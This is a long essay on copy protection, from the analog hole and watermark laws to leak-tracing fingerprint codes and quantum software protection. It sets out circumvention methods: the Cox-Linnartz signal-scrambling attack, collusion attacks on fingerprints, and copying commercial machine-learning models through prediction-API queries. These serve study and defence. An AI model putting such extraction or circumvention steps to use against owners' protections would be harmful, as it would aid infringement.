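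Makers of DVD players accepted the studios' rules by contract because their players needed a key to decrypt discs. An analog recorder doesn't need a key, so the studios couldn't impose watermark detectors the same way. Manufacturers had no reason to add them voluntarily, since a recorder that obeyed the watermark would be less useful than a competitor's that ignored it. The studios therefore needed a law that covered every recorder, including imports.

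Even a law would have left the existing machines in use. Schoen wrote that the world had long had more analog-to-digital converter chips than people, and that hobbyists could probably build a video recorder from general-purpose parts. If the internet spread illegal copies as efficiently as the studios said, a few such machines would be enough to supply it.

He also described a method that Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz had published in 1998 for copying a watermarked film on a compliant recorder. The copier scrambles the analog signal before it enters the recorder, for example by swapping light and dark. The detector finds no watermark in the scrambled picture, so the recorder saves it. The copier then reverses the scrambling on a computer to get a watchable film. The picture is ruined only temporarily, whereas watermark designers had assumed that an attacker wouldn't ruin it to hide the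 mark. A stronger watermark doesn't help, because the method doesn't depend on how any particular mark works. Cox and Linnartz suggested that recorders could reject anything that wasn't in a recognised video format, but noted that this would severely limit what the recorders could do.

### The bill to bind every recorder

In December 2005, two members of Congress, James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers, introduced the bill that the studios needed. The *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005) would have required nearly all new consumer devices that digitize analog video to look for and obey CGMS-A flags and a watermark called VEIL.

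VEIL (Video Encoded Invisible Light) began as a way for television programmes to send signals to toys. The bill used it to check the flags. If a device found the watermark but no flags, or flags that indicated no restrictions, it had to treat the flags as removed or altered, and could show the programme but not let anyone keep a copy. Felten noticed that SDMI had used the same logic. He expected VEIL to be weaker than SDMI's watermarks, because VEIL's designers had worried about accidental loss of the signal and had no reason to expect toy owners to attack it.

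How much a customer could copy would have depended on how the programme arrived:

| Type of programme | Strictest copying rule allowed |
|---|---|
| Discs and tapes, video on demand, pay-per-view | No copies |
| Subscription channels | One generation of copies |
| Free broadcasts | Any number of copies, but no sending them outside the home |

A device could hold a programme marked "no copies" for at most 90 minutes and then had to destroy it. Permitted copies had to use an approved method or be locked to the machine that made them. Anyone selling a device that broke the rules risked damages of $200 to $2,500 per device. Anyone who did so wilfully and for profit could have faced a fine of up to $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence.

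The bill would have taken away some of what consumers could already do, although Zitter told Next TV that they would keep every ability they had. At the time, a customer could record a pay-per-view film from the analog output and keep it, but the bill would have required new recorders to erase it. The rules for subscription channels like HBO's own were less strict, but they would still have locked a copy to one machine, a limit customers didn't have before.

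The bill excluded professional equipment, unless ordinary consumers commonly bought it. A post on Princeton CITP argued that Hollywood had exempted itself from the inconvenience of its own law and would benefit from the trouble the law caused amateur film-makers. Neuros, which made digital recorders, protested that the bill would outlaw its products while pirates kept using better tools that were already illegal. The bill would probably also have banned recording software that users could modify, since it called for regulations to ensure that nobody could defeat the restrictions with generally available tools. Felten confirmed to a reader that open-source recorders would be illegal.

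He also tried to find out what the bill required. He wrote in Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) that the company that sold VEIL would show him the specification only if he paid $10,000 and promised not to discuss it with anyone. Even then, he would have seen only how to detect the watermark, not how to insert it. The bill said that any negotiations about improving VEIL should be "open and public".

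The bill went to a House subcommittee in 2006 and got no further. Even if passed, it would have left a large part of the hole open, because it covered only video signals in formats on an official list. The light from a television isn't such a signal, so the rules wouldn't have applied to a camera filming a screen. Requiring a detector in every camera would have been far more intrusive, and the detector would have had to find the watermark in pictures filmed at an angle and in poor light.

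### The safety valve

Copyright holders contradicted themselves by campaigning to close the hole, since they had earlier argued that it left people a way to make lawful copies. Much of that copying is fair use, which under US law can include copying an excerpt for criticism, teaching or research.

According to Ohm, courts accepted similar arguments in *Corley*, which concerned a magazine that had published the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS, and *321 Studios*, which concerned a company that sold software for copying DVDs. In *Corley*, the appeals court noted that people could still point a camera at the screen, and held that fair use doesn't guarantee anyone a copy as good as the original.

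Some legal scholars objected that capture was too complicated or expensive for most people to be a real alternative. The 2007 experiment suggests they were wrong about music, since anyone with two computers and a cable could capture it. But capture is an alternative only while analog copying remains possible. EFF called the hole "the last line of defense for fair use", and Schoen wrote that if the industry succeeded in restricting analog copying, its assurances would "no longer hold water". Gigi Sohn, the president of Public Knowledge, asked Congress in November 2005 not to close the hole without also changing the circumvention law to protect fair use.

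The industry's two positions are less contradictory than they sound. A teacher showing a two-minute clip can put up with a blurry picture that few people would accept for a whole film, so a company could consistently want analog copies that were good enough to quote from but too poor to replace the original. Ohm made the related point that badly degraded copies are a weak substitute for fair use but also less of a threat to sales. Lowering the quality of analog outputs would fit the industry's reasoning, but the 2005 bill would not, because it would have made new recorders reject some programmes altogether, including excerpts that people could legally copy.

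An industry group began meeting in 2003 to discuss the analog hole. Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology proposed asking companies that offered anti-copying technology what would happen to lawful copying. Schoen reported that the group removed these questions from its questionnaire before sending it out.

### Closing the outputs

The studios had more success with players than with recorders, because player manufacturers needed their keys to decrypt discs. Blu-ray discs are encrypted with a system called AACS, and its licence let the studios control the players' analog output.

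One of its tools was the Image Constraint Token, a marker that a studio could put on a disc. The token made players reduce the picture on their analog outputs from as many as 1920 × 1080 pixels to 960 × 540, a quarter as many. The result was still slightly better than a DVD. The token did not affect sound or encrypted digital outputs.

The licence then phased out analog video in two stages, which the industry called the "analog sunset". Players manufactured after the end of 2010 could send only standard-definition pictures through their analog sockets, and after the end of 2013 manufacturers could no longer make or sell players that sent Blu-ray films through those sockets. Just after the first limit took effect, Consumer Reports (2011) wrote that Hollywood was finally "plugging the analog hole", though shops could go on selling existing models with high-definition analog sockets through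 2013. Sony's *What is Analog Sunset?*, a support page last revised in July 2025, still explains the rules.

The sunset achieved the failed bill's aim without a new law, closing the analog hole in its narrow, original sense for new Blu-ray players. EFF objected that this would not affect piracy, because pirates had already broken the discs' encryption and could copy the films at full quality. It did affect paying customers with older high-definition televisions, who could no longer get the best picture from a new player.

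Cable and satellite companies needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to turn off individual outputs on a customer's set-top box. The FCC had banned this, partly because it would stop people from recording programmes to watch later. Public Knowledge recalled that the FCC had thought the companies already had adequate tools, since they could disable compromised digital outputs and lower the resolution of analog ones. The MPAA asked for a waiver so that studios could offer new films at home before they came out on DVD. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) rejected the request as filed but granted a narrower version, which let companies shut off analog outputs during such a film for 90 days or until it was available on disc or online. TV Technology's *FCC approves selectable output control; studios skittish about using it* reported that no major studio had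 announced a plan to use the new power. The studios still had to settle when to release films to cable and at what price, which was a sensitive subject.

With analog outputs gone, a copier could try to record the digital signal on the cable to the television. A recorder without a valid HDCP key receives nothing it can use. If someone extracts the key from a television and builds it into a copying device, the licensing body can revoke that key, and players won't send films to any device using it. Revocation largely stopped working for the first generation of HDCP in September 2010, when someone published the master key. Anyone who had it could generate new device keys faster than the licensing body could revoke them. A later version uses different keys, and streaming services can require it for their highest-resolution films. Neither version protects the picture once the television has decrypted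 it.

### Blocked screenshots in 2025 and 2026

On phones and computers, recording software has replaced the cable as the easiest way to capture a picture. An app can mark its window as protected. The operating system then still displays the window but leaves it out of the images it supplies to other programs, so a screenshot or screen recording shows a black or empty area. Like a watermark, this protection works only if other products enforce it, but here only the operating system has to, because ordinary screen recorders must get their images from it.

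Streaming services have used such protection for years, and it has spread to private communication. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Windows 11 to keep people's chats out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. The same month, Microsoft announced a similar block for Teams meetings. People joining from devices that couldn't enforce it would get only the sound.

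Unlike film DRM, Signal's block protects users from other software on their own computers, and a user who wants to take screenshots can turn it off. The user has no reason to circumvent it, so the usual argument against client-side protection doesn't apply. Teams is closer to film DRM, since the organiser of a meeting wants to restrict the people watching it.

Blocking is effective against automatic capture and against people who press the screenshot button without thinking, but it doesn't stop someone from photographing or filming the screen with a second phone. Films still have some protection because the camera makes the picture worse, although pirates who extract the keys from a streaming service's DRM get the original file. Text messages and confidential slides have almost none, because even a crooked, grainy, badly lit photograph preserves all the words if they are legible, and someone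 without a camera can write them down.

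## Whether one leaked copy is enough

The fourth premise of the argument against copy protection is that one copy is enough to supply everyone who wants one. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers, gave this premise its best-known defence. They used "darknet" for all the networks and habits by which people share copied works, including file-sharing programs, CDs that people burn for friends and passwords that they pass around by e-mail. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.)

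They made three assumptions:

1. Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If a few experts break a work's copy protection, or the work leaks before anyone has protected it, users will pass copies along until everyone who wants one has it.

A darknet needs much the same things as a legal distributor: a way to add new works, a network to carry them, devices to play them, search, and storage. Biddle and colleagues described the industry's countermeasures as attempts to remove one of these. DRM is meant to keep new works out, and compulsory watermark detectors would stop devices from playing copied works.

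Lawsuits mostly targeted search, and they had more success. Napster, the first big file-sharing service, left the songs on its users' computers but kept the index, so a court could order it to block searches. Users left as the index shrank. Napster's successor, Gnutella, had no central index, but most of its users downloaded without sharing anything. A tiny fraction of the computers therefore supplied most of the files, and copyright holders could identify the owners of those computers.

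Biddle and colleagues expected sharing to survive even if the courts closed every global network. People would go back to copying among friends, as they had with cassettes, but with large hard disks and encrypted connections. A student who belonged to a family, a dormitory and a circle of old school friends would carry films from one group to another. Everyone could find the 20 most popular titles even if very few people took part.

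Edward Felten summarised the argument in Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002) as saying that copy protection has to be perfect, because nobody can stop file sharing, and has little hope of achieving that. He called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

### Break once, break everywhere

The Microsoft engineers used a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", in a slightly different sense. It describes a protection scheme where someone who breaks one device can use what they learned to break all the others of its kind. Their main example was the DVD encryption system. After one group worked out how to undo it, the method spread on websites and even T-shirts.

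Schneier (2001), in an essay on copy prevention in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, explained why one successful attacker matters more for software than for physical locks. A safe that keeps out 99.9 percent of burglars is good, because the others will rarely try it, but a copy-protection scheme that keeps out 99.9 percent of hackers is bad, because one remaining hacker can turn the break into a program and give it to everybody. People can also teach each other to hot-wire a car, but each of them has to learn the skill, while the program's users don't have to learn anything.

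Designers can make a break harder to reuse. John Erickson, commenting on Princeton CITP's 2006 post on DRM, called the "break once" criticism old-fashioned because newer systems customised the decryption software for each machine and encrypted each file to match. Pay-television companies can also limit the damage from a break. Biddle and colleagues noted that a company's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key, so a cable operator that can send different signals to small areas is safer than a satellite operator that broadcasts to millions of homes.

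This protects the other devices but not the film. A pirate who spends six months breaking into one player may learn nothing that helps with a second, but still has an unlocked copy of every film the first player could decrypt, and those copies will play on anything. Someone who films the screen doesn't have to break into any player. For films and songs, then, a scheme can completely prevent "break once, break everywhere" and still fail in Felten's sense.

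### A million customers or twenty reviewers

Suppose that each of N recipients independently leaks a work with probability p. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
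| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

A studio with a million customers can make its protection ten times better and still expect a leak. To bring the risk of any leak down to 1 percent, it would need customers so reliable, or a lock so good, that only one recipient in 100 million leaked the film. At that rate, a film sent to only 20 recipients would be almost perfectly safe.

Real recipients aren't independent. If somebody publishes a program that removes the protection, p rises for everyone at once. A very well-designed player might have protection that none of its owners can break, so that a million of them are hardly more dangerous than a thousand, at least until one of them records the screen with a camera. Recipients also differ a lot in how likely they are to leak.

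For the 2003 study *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, Byers, Cranor and colleagues looked for 312 popular films on file-sharing networks and found 183 of them, in 285 different copies. They searched the copies for signs of where they came from, such as a microphone visible at the top of the picture, a running time code, or the words "For your consideration", which studios put on discs for awards voters. They estimated that insiders had leaked 77 percent of the copies, counting everyone except the final customer as an insider, including cinema projectionists and staff at disc factories. An unfinished version of *The Hulk* reached the internet two weeks before the film opened. An employee of an advertising firm had given a tape to a friend, who gave it to the man who posted it.

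A film can leak from a fairly small group if its members have early access and some reason to pass it on. With 5,000 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance that each leaks, the formula gives a 99 percent chance of at least one leak. But a studio can do more to stop these people from leaking than it can to stop its customers, because, as Byers and colleagues pointed out, there are far fewer of them and they have jobs to lose.

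Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works with many recipients. Their first assumption covers only "widely distributed" works, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

They also said the outcome depends on the network. If sharing were instantaneous and reached everyone, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. But if people shared only within small groups that had no contact with each other, "even BOBE-weak DRM systems are highly effective" (BOBE stands for "break once, break everywhere"). They suspected that the details of a DRM system might matter less than whether people could search the whole darknet at once. Felten's three-step summary mentions widespread file sharing but omits that the argument covers only widely distributed works. Without that limit, the paper sounds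 like a proof that no secret can be kept from anyone.

### A copy for everyone, and who takes it

There is good evidence that one copy of a popular film can spread worldwide when people share it on large networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Employee at Multinational DVD Company Sentenced to Over Four Years Prison* (2025) describes the case of Steven Hale, who stole more than a thousand discs from the company where he worked. He sold one, a Blu-ray of *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, and somebody got past its encryption and put the film online more than a month before the disc's release. People downloaded it tens of millions of times. Copies can also spread quickly. In December 2015, *The Hateful Eight* and *The Revenant* each reached more than 1.3 million computers within 24 hours, according to figures from the piracy analysts Excipio in TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener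 to Alcon Executive*.

Even if one leaked copy can reach everyone, protection is futile as a business measure only if people who would otherwise have paid take the free copy instead. The Justice Department put the loss on *Spider-Man* at tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few dollars per download, so even on that estimate most of the downloads can't have replaced the sale of a disc. TheWrap also reported that copies of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* had leaked that same December, with little measurable effect on its opening weekend. Four days after its American release, the film was on course to become the highest-grossing of all time. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported in *Imagine no possessions* (2021) that the many academic studies of whether online piracy reduces legal sales had reached no general consensus.

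Bruce Boyden, the lawyer who had compared DRM to the lock on a house, wasn't persuaded by the darknet paper on this point, because it ignored how illegitimate the darknet seemed to most people. A house lock is easy to pick, but it makes clear that going in is wrong. Boyden suggested that a digital lock might make leaked copies seem illegitimate in the same way, though he admitted this was speculation. The 2007 survey gives the idea some support, since most of the file-sharers in it said they would pay something for a legal song. But they were already using the illegal networks, so the stigma can't have been very strong.

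When Boyden asked for published work on the other side, Felten's list included the darknet paper and *If Piracy is the Problem, Is DRM the Answer?*, a 2003 report by Stuart Haber and colleagues at HP Labs. They concluded that DRM was ineffective against piracy, because the few users who could remove it would supply the sharing networks, and that the industry might do best to compete with the pirates.

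Biddle and colleagues had reached the same view by comparing songs sold with and without DRM. Both cost money, but a song without DRM is as useful as a pirated copy, while one with DRM is less useful because the customer can't do as much with it. Stronger protection may therefore drive customers to the darknet, and a seller would probably earn more without it. The researchers advised sellers to compete "on the darknet's own terms", which meant convenience and low cost.

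The music industry eventually dropped DRM. EFF, which checked the darknet assumptions against events each year, wrote that 2008 might be remembered as the year online music went DRM-free. Film companies kept using DRM. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined or very thrifty people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars, so low prices and convenience can also protect a seller who uses DRM.

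### Stopping casual copies and delaying the first one

A seller who accepts that someone will make a copy can still try to stop casual copying, delay the first leak, or find out who was responsible.

In April 2003, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list argued that DRM only had to be hard enough that 80 or 90 percent of people couldn't crack it. Botz (2003) replied that the other 10 percent would give cracked copies to everyone else. He wrote that the only way to prevent this was to attack people's freedom to communicate, which worried him more than whether any particular DRM scheme worked.

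Botz is right about a hit film, but less obviously right about works that few people want. In the Princeton thread, one of Boyden's opponents said that a shared file spreads exponentially and reaches everyone who wants it within a few days. Boyden accepted this for very popular files, but said that old or obscure ones might have so few sources that removing some would make a difference. If nobody has uploaded a work, anyone who wants a free copy has to get it from someone they know, and even a weak lock may prevent that. Business customers are another exception. Biddle and colleagues thought that sellers to corporations had less to fear, because most corporations try to obey the law and police their own networks.

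Delay is a more promising aim for popular works. Suppose that a million people own a film and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leaking it. The studio can expect ten leaks a year, the first of them after about five weeks on average. If it makes its protection ten times better, the average wait for the first leak rises to a year. The improvement doesn't save the film in the long run, but a year may cover most of the period in which the film makes money. (How long a lead lasts is also a central question for companies whose AI models rivals are trying to match.)

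Byers and colleagues called the quality pirates wanted "freshness". Demand and advertising are highest when a film is new, and a copy is especially valuable if nobody can buy the film yet. Delaying the first copy is therefore valuable, but DVD encryption often comes too late to do so. Of the films in their sample that were already out on DVD, only 5 percent had first appeared on an index of pirated files after the DVD's release date. People could already download the others by the time the encrypted DVDs came out, although some of the early copies were shaky recordings made in a cinema. Pirates could almost never get a copy that was both fresh and good without an insider's help.

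Some locks last much longer than others. According to commenters in the Princeton thread, people were copying Xbox 360 games within about six months of the console's release, while the newest access cards for the satellite service DirecTV had gone unhacked for more than two years. Another commenter had seen piracy in a Latin American country where the encryption on satellite boxes changed about once a month. A local businessman sold hacked cards and hand-delivered new ones within a day or so of each change.

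### Tracing the leaker

A seller can trace a leak by putting a fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs for each recipient, in every copy of a work. Fingerprints avoid some of the problems of watermarks that recorders must detect and obey. Only the seller needs to read a fingerprint, so no secret key has to be stored in millions of devices. Pirates also have trouble telling whether they have removed a fingerprint, because they can't test for it on a recorder as they can for a watermark.

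In 2002, Biddle and colleagues were unsure whether fingerprints would deter anyone. There was no legal precedent for using fingerprints as evidence, and the researchers expected such cases to be hard to prove. One of the first successes came in January 2004, when the FBI arrested Russell Sprague after films up for Academy Awards appeared online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), the studios had put a new mark in the tapes they sent to awards voters that could link each tape to its recipient.

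The marks on seven films led to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had given Sprague about 60 films a year for at least three years. According to a second press release from the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), Caridi admitted sending him the tapes, and Sprague pleaded guilty. The tapes were VHS, an analog format, and Sprague had digitised them, so the marks had survived a conversion that removes most other protection.

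#### Combining several copies

Pirates can attack fingerprints by working together. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) explains that wherever two marked copies differ, the difference must be part of the fingerprint, so pirates who compare their copies can find it and alter it. They can't find the parts of the fingerprint that are the same in all their copies.

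A proposal by Paul Kocher's firm, Cryptography Research, shows how much difference one more copy can make. In its example, a 90-minute film has 162,000 frames, and 1,620 of them exist in two versions that look alike to viewers. Each player can decrypt only one version of each, and the sequence of versions identifies the player. If pirates combine the output of c players, the studio tries to trace them by looking for a group of c players whose copies could together have produced the pirated one. It can rule out an innocent group if, at even one of these 1,620 frames, all the group's copies have the version that the pirated copy lacks. The chance of this is 1/2^c per frame, so the probability that an innocent group is not ruled out is (1 − 1/2^c)^1620.

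For four players, that probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A billion players can form about 4 × 10³⁴ groups of four, so the studio should find the guilty group and no others. For five players, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²³ and there are about 8 × 10⁴² possible groups, so about 4 × 10²⁰ innocent groups would fit the evidence as well as the guilty one. An anonymous writer, signing as Nomen Nescio, pointed out this jump in a message quoted in Back's *the futility of DRM* (2003).

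The studio might still catch one of the five pirates, because it doesn't have to identify the whole group. Boneh and Shaw designed fingerprints that reveal at least one member. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) recounts their proof that some risk of error always remains when people combine copies with two-version marks. For c pirates among N users and an error probability of e, their method needs about c⁴ × ln(N/e) × ln(1/e) marks. Anonymous (2003), another contributor to the mailing list, calculated that with six pirates, a billion users and a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, the studio would need more than one mark in every frame.

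In the same year, the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Laarhoven, 2019) describes how it works. For each marked position, the studio secretly picks a random probability, often close to 0 or 1, and uses it to decide at random which version each customer gets, so one of the two versions is often rare. When a pirated copy turns up, every customer gains points where their copy matches it and loses points where it doesn't, and a match on a rare version earns the most. Each part of the pirated copy came from someone in the group, so the pirates' totals should be well above those of innocent customers.

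Tardos proved that the number of marks has to grow with the square of the number of pirates, but no faster. *The Blob* (2020) gives the required length as roughly (π²/2) × c² × ln(N/e). For a billion users and a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, the two formulas give:

| Pirates combining copies | Marks needed, Boneh and Shaw | Marks needed, Tardos |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49,000 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 119,000 | 3,400 |
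| 6 | 247,000 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 1.9 million | 13,600 |

With one mark per frame in a 90-minute film, the older code could identify a member of a group of five pirates, and Tardos's code could do so in a group of about 34. These figures assume that the pirates can't damage marks they haven't found. If they erase half of those marks, the code has to be four times as long.

#### Whose copy was it?

Adam Back had a simpler objection. A film rental brings in only a few dollars, so the seller can't afford to check a customer's identity carefully. Instead of collecting six copies and comparing them, a pirate can rent one under a false name, claim that someone stole it, or break into a stranger's computer and take the film. The fingerprint will be intact but will lead to the wrong person or to nobody.

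Nomen Nescio (2003) replied that the firm planned to identify the player, not its owner, and to block that player from playing future releases. This works even if the owner used a false name, but it reduces the penalty to the price of a new player. It also punishes the wrong person if the pirate broke into someone else's machine.

Back's objection is weaker when the seller knows the recipients, as the Academy knew Caridi. Even then, a recipient may have a plausible excuse. A mark in the leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* led to Andrew Kosove, the co-head of a film company, according to The Next Web's *Pirated movie traced to Hollywood executive* (2015). An office assistant had signed for the disc, and Kosove said he had never seen it.

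## Why a program is harder to copy from its output than a film

The argument against copy protection rests on the assumption that a work is the same every time someone plays it. This is true of a film, so recording it once captures all of it. A program responds to its user, so a recording of one session shows only how it responded to that user's inputs. For example, filming a friend playing a video game doesn't produce a copy of the game that someone else can play.

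In April 2003, Nomen Nescio, a pseudonymous contributor to the cryptography mailing list, agreed with Adam Back that DRM couldn't protect films and music in the long run, but suggested that it might protect "active content" such as games. A seller could supply an encrypted program that ran only on a "black box" processor. Nescio wrote that this, unlike DRM for films, "does not seem to contradict the laws of physics".

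A camera can record the screen of a perfectly sealed games console, just as it can record a sealed television, but the recording contains only the frames from that session. The rules that produced those frames stay inside the console, as they stay on the server when a company runs a program there.

Nomen Nescio expected entertainment to move in this direction over the following decades, with songs and films that changed at every playing. Ordinary recordings might then seem like "cheap, 1-dimensional shadows of the real thing". But a recording of one version is still a complete song, which may be all that many listeners want. Interactivity protects a seller only to the extent that customers are paying for it.

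### Frames and chess positions

A two-hour film at 24 frames per second has 2 × 3,600 × 24 = 172,800 frames, and a camera can record all of them in two hours. A chess program must be able to reply to any legal position. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives the commonly cited figure of about 10⁴⁵ legal positions, while *Sequencing Chess* (2016) estimates 10⁴², with an uncertainty of seven orders of magnitude in either direction. Even with 10⁴² positions, someone recording a billion of the program's replies every second would need about 3 × 10²⁵ years to cover them all.

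Someone may still be able to copy a program without seeing every reply. A program that doubles any number has infinitely many possible inputs, but most people would work out what it does after three or four examples.

### Learnable functions

A function is a rule that gives an output for each input. It is learnable if somebody can reproduce it after seeing its outputs on a feasible number of inputs. Theorists usually call a number feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

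Suppose a seller offers a program that calculates f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b, where the three weights and the constant b are secret. It might estimate the price of a house from its floor area, age and number of rooms. A copier needs four queries:

| Input | Output | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 5 | b = 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 7 | w₁ = 7 − 5 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 | w₂ = 4 − 5 = −1 |
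| (0, 0, 1) | 8 | w₃ = 8 − 5 = 3 |

The copier can now calculate every other output without the program. For example, f(10, 4, 2) = 20 − 4 + 6 + 5 = 27. A linear function of d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough.

The method works only if the copier knows, or correctly guesses, that the function is linear, because countless other functions would give the same four outputs. Theorists therefore call a whole family of functions "learnable", not a single function. The copier knows the family and has to find out which member the seller is using.

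Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, solved equations like these to copy models on commercial machine-learning services. Customers could train a prediction model and let other people query it. Logistic regression, a common type of model, calculates a linear function z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The services reported p to many decimal places. A copier can recover z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives a linear equation in the unknown weights.

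Tramèr and colleagues copied one such model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. When a service gave only its verdict, without the probability, they could still match several types of model on more than 99 percent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

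A password checker is at the opposite extreme. Suppose it accepts one random 128-bit password and rejects everything else. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible passwords, and each wrong guess rules out only one. Someone who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding the password.

The copier could instead write a program that rejects every input. It would agree with the original on all inputs but one, but it would be worthless because the customer needs the checker to recognise that one input. A definition of learnability therefore has to specify which inputs matter. The password also has to stay secret, because a copier who records a legitimate user typing it in can reproduce the whole program from that one session.

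A film fits the same description. Its input is a moment in the running time, its output is the picture and sound at that moment, and one playing covers every input. A comparison of the three shows that the number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard something is to copy:

| What the customer gets | Possible inputs | Inputs needed for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour film | 172,800 | All of them, in one playing |
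| Linear function of three 32-bit numbers | About 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 |
| Checker for a random 128-bit password | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ on average |

Many programs also have memory, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rebuild 18 electronic circuits that they can only probe from outside. The agents must find input sequences that expose differences between their version and the original. A recording of ordinary use might not include these sequences.

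### Information that nobody can copy

A copier who can access the code can duplicate it without having to understand it. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to understand, doesn't prevent this, because a copy of the rewritten program works just as well.

Quantum physics allows a way around Bruce Schneier's rule that bits can always be copied, by storing the program in quantum bits, or qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, and reading it doesn't change it. A qubit can also be in a combination of the two. For example, a photon can store a qubit in its polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. If vertical means 0 and horizontal means 1, a photon polarised at 45 degrees is an equal combination. A filter that tests for vertical polarisation will pass or block this photon with equal probability, and the test destroys the original angle, so someone who doesn't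 know the angle can't discover it from one photon.

No one can build a machine that copies the photon without measuring it, either. Suppose a machine correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11. Two copies of the original combination would be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is a different state. Physicists published this result, the no-cloning theorem, in 1982. It applies only to unknown states, so someone who knows the photon's angle can make as many copies as they like. A manufacturer can therefore produce things that its customers can't duplicate.

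In about 1970, the physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed using quantum states for money. Each banknote would contain n photons with polarisations known only to the bank. A forger's chance of producing an extra note that passed the bank's test would be at most (3/4)ⁿ, or about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 photons.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011, first presented in 2009) whether the same physics could protect software. The vendor would supply a program as a quantum state. A customer with a quantum computer could use the state to calculate the program's output for any input, as often as they liked, but couldn't turn it into two states that both worked. They could give the program away, but would then no longer have it, as with a printed book.

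Measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it, but the measurement barely changes the state if the result is almost certain in advance. A good program gives the right answer almost every time, so it can be used repeatedly.

### Which programs quantum states can protect

Aaronson showed that this protection fails for every learnable function. A pirate buys a legitimate program, runs it on whatever inputs the learning method requires, and uses the answers to build an ordinary program that can be copied without limit. To pirate the linear function above, someone would run the quantum program four times and write down three weights and a constant, without ever cloning the quantum state. Protection also fails if pirates know the program is one of a short list, since they can identify it by finding inputs on which the candidates differ.

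A film stored in a quantum state would be no safer from copying than an ordinary one. Nobody could clone the state, but a camera could still record the picture.

Aaronson proved that a vendor can protect any unlearnable family of functions if everyone, including the pirate, can use a quantum oracle. This is a large assumption. A quantum oracle is an imaginary box that carries out a fixed quantum operation and that nobody can open.

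The program works like a token for the box, which calculates f(x) only for someone who presents the right random quantum state. If a pirate turns one program into several, each copy that uses the box needs its own token, and the pirate can't clone tokens. A copy that works without the box must contain the function itself, so the pirate must have learned the function from its outputs, which is impossible if the function is unlearnable. The proof covered only pirates who more than doubled the number of programs they had.

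Nobody can build the box, so a software company couldn't use this design. But it does show that any proof that quantum copy protection is impossible for all unlearnable functions would have to use facts about the inner workings of real programs. Aaronson also showed that a pirate with unlimited computing power could break any scheme, so the laws of physics alone can't protect a program. A scheme's security has to depend on some calculation being too slow in practice.

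In *More is Less*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) considered pirates who want only one extra copy. Their scheme, which also relies on an imaginary box, covers many unlearnable functions, including ones that decrypt messages or sign documents. The pirate must either learn the function or clone a state of n qubits, and cloning takes on the order of 2^(n/2) uses of the box. For 128 qubits, that is about 10¹⁹ uses. Earlier proofs had left open whether having many copies makes it easier to produce another. Hao and colleagues proved that extra copies don't significantly help with cloning unless the pirate has roughly 2ⁿ of them.

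#### Unlearnable functions that resist protection

Without the imaginary box, some functions can't be protected from copying even though they can't be learned from their outputs. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, constructed such functions using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

In simplified form, the program contains a secret password and gives an encrypted version of it to anyone who asks. If someone enters the password itself, the program returns a second secret. Someone who can only send queries can't decrypt the password, so they can't get the second secret. But someone who has the program, even as a quantum state, can run it on the encrypted password and get the second secret in encrypted form. The program also supplies a tool that recognises the encrypted second secret and reveals what that person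 needs to write the whole program in ordinary code.

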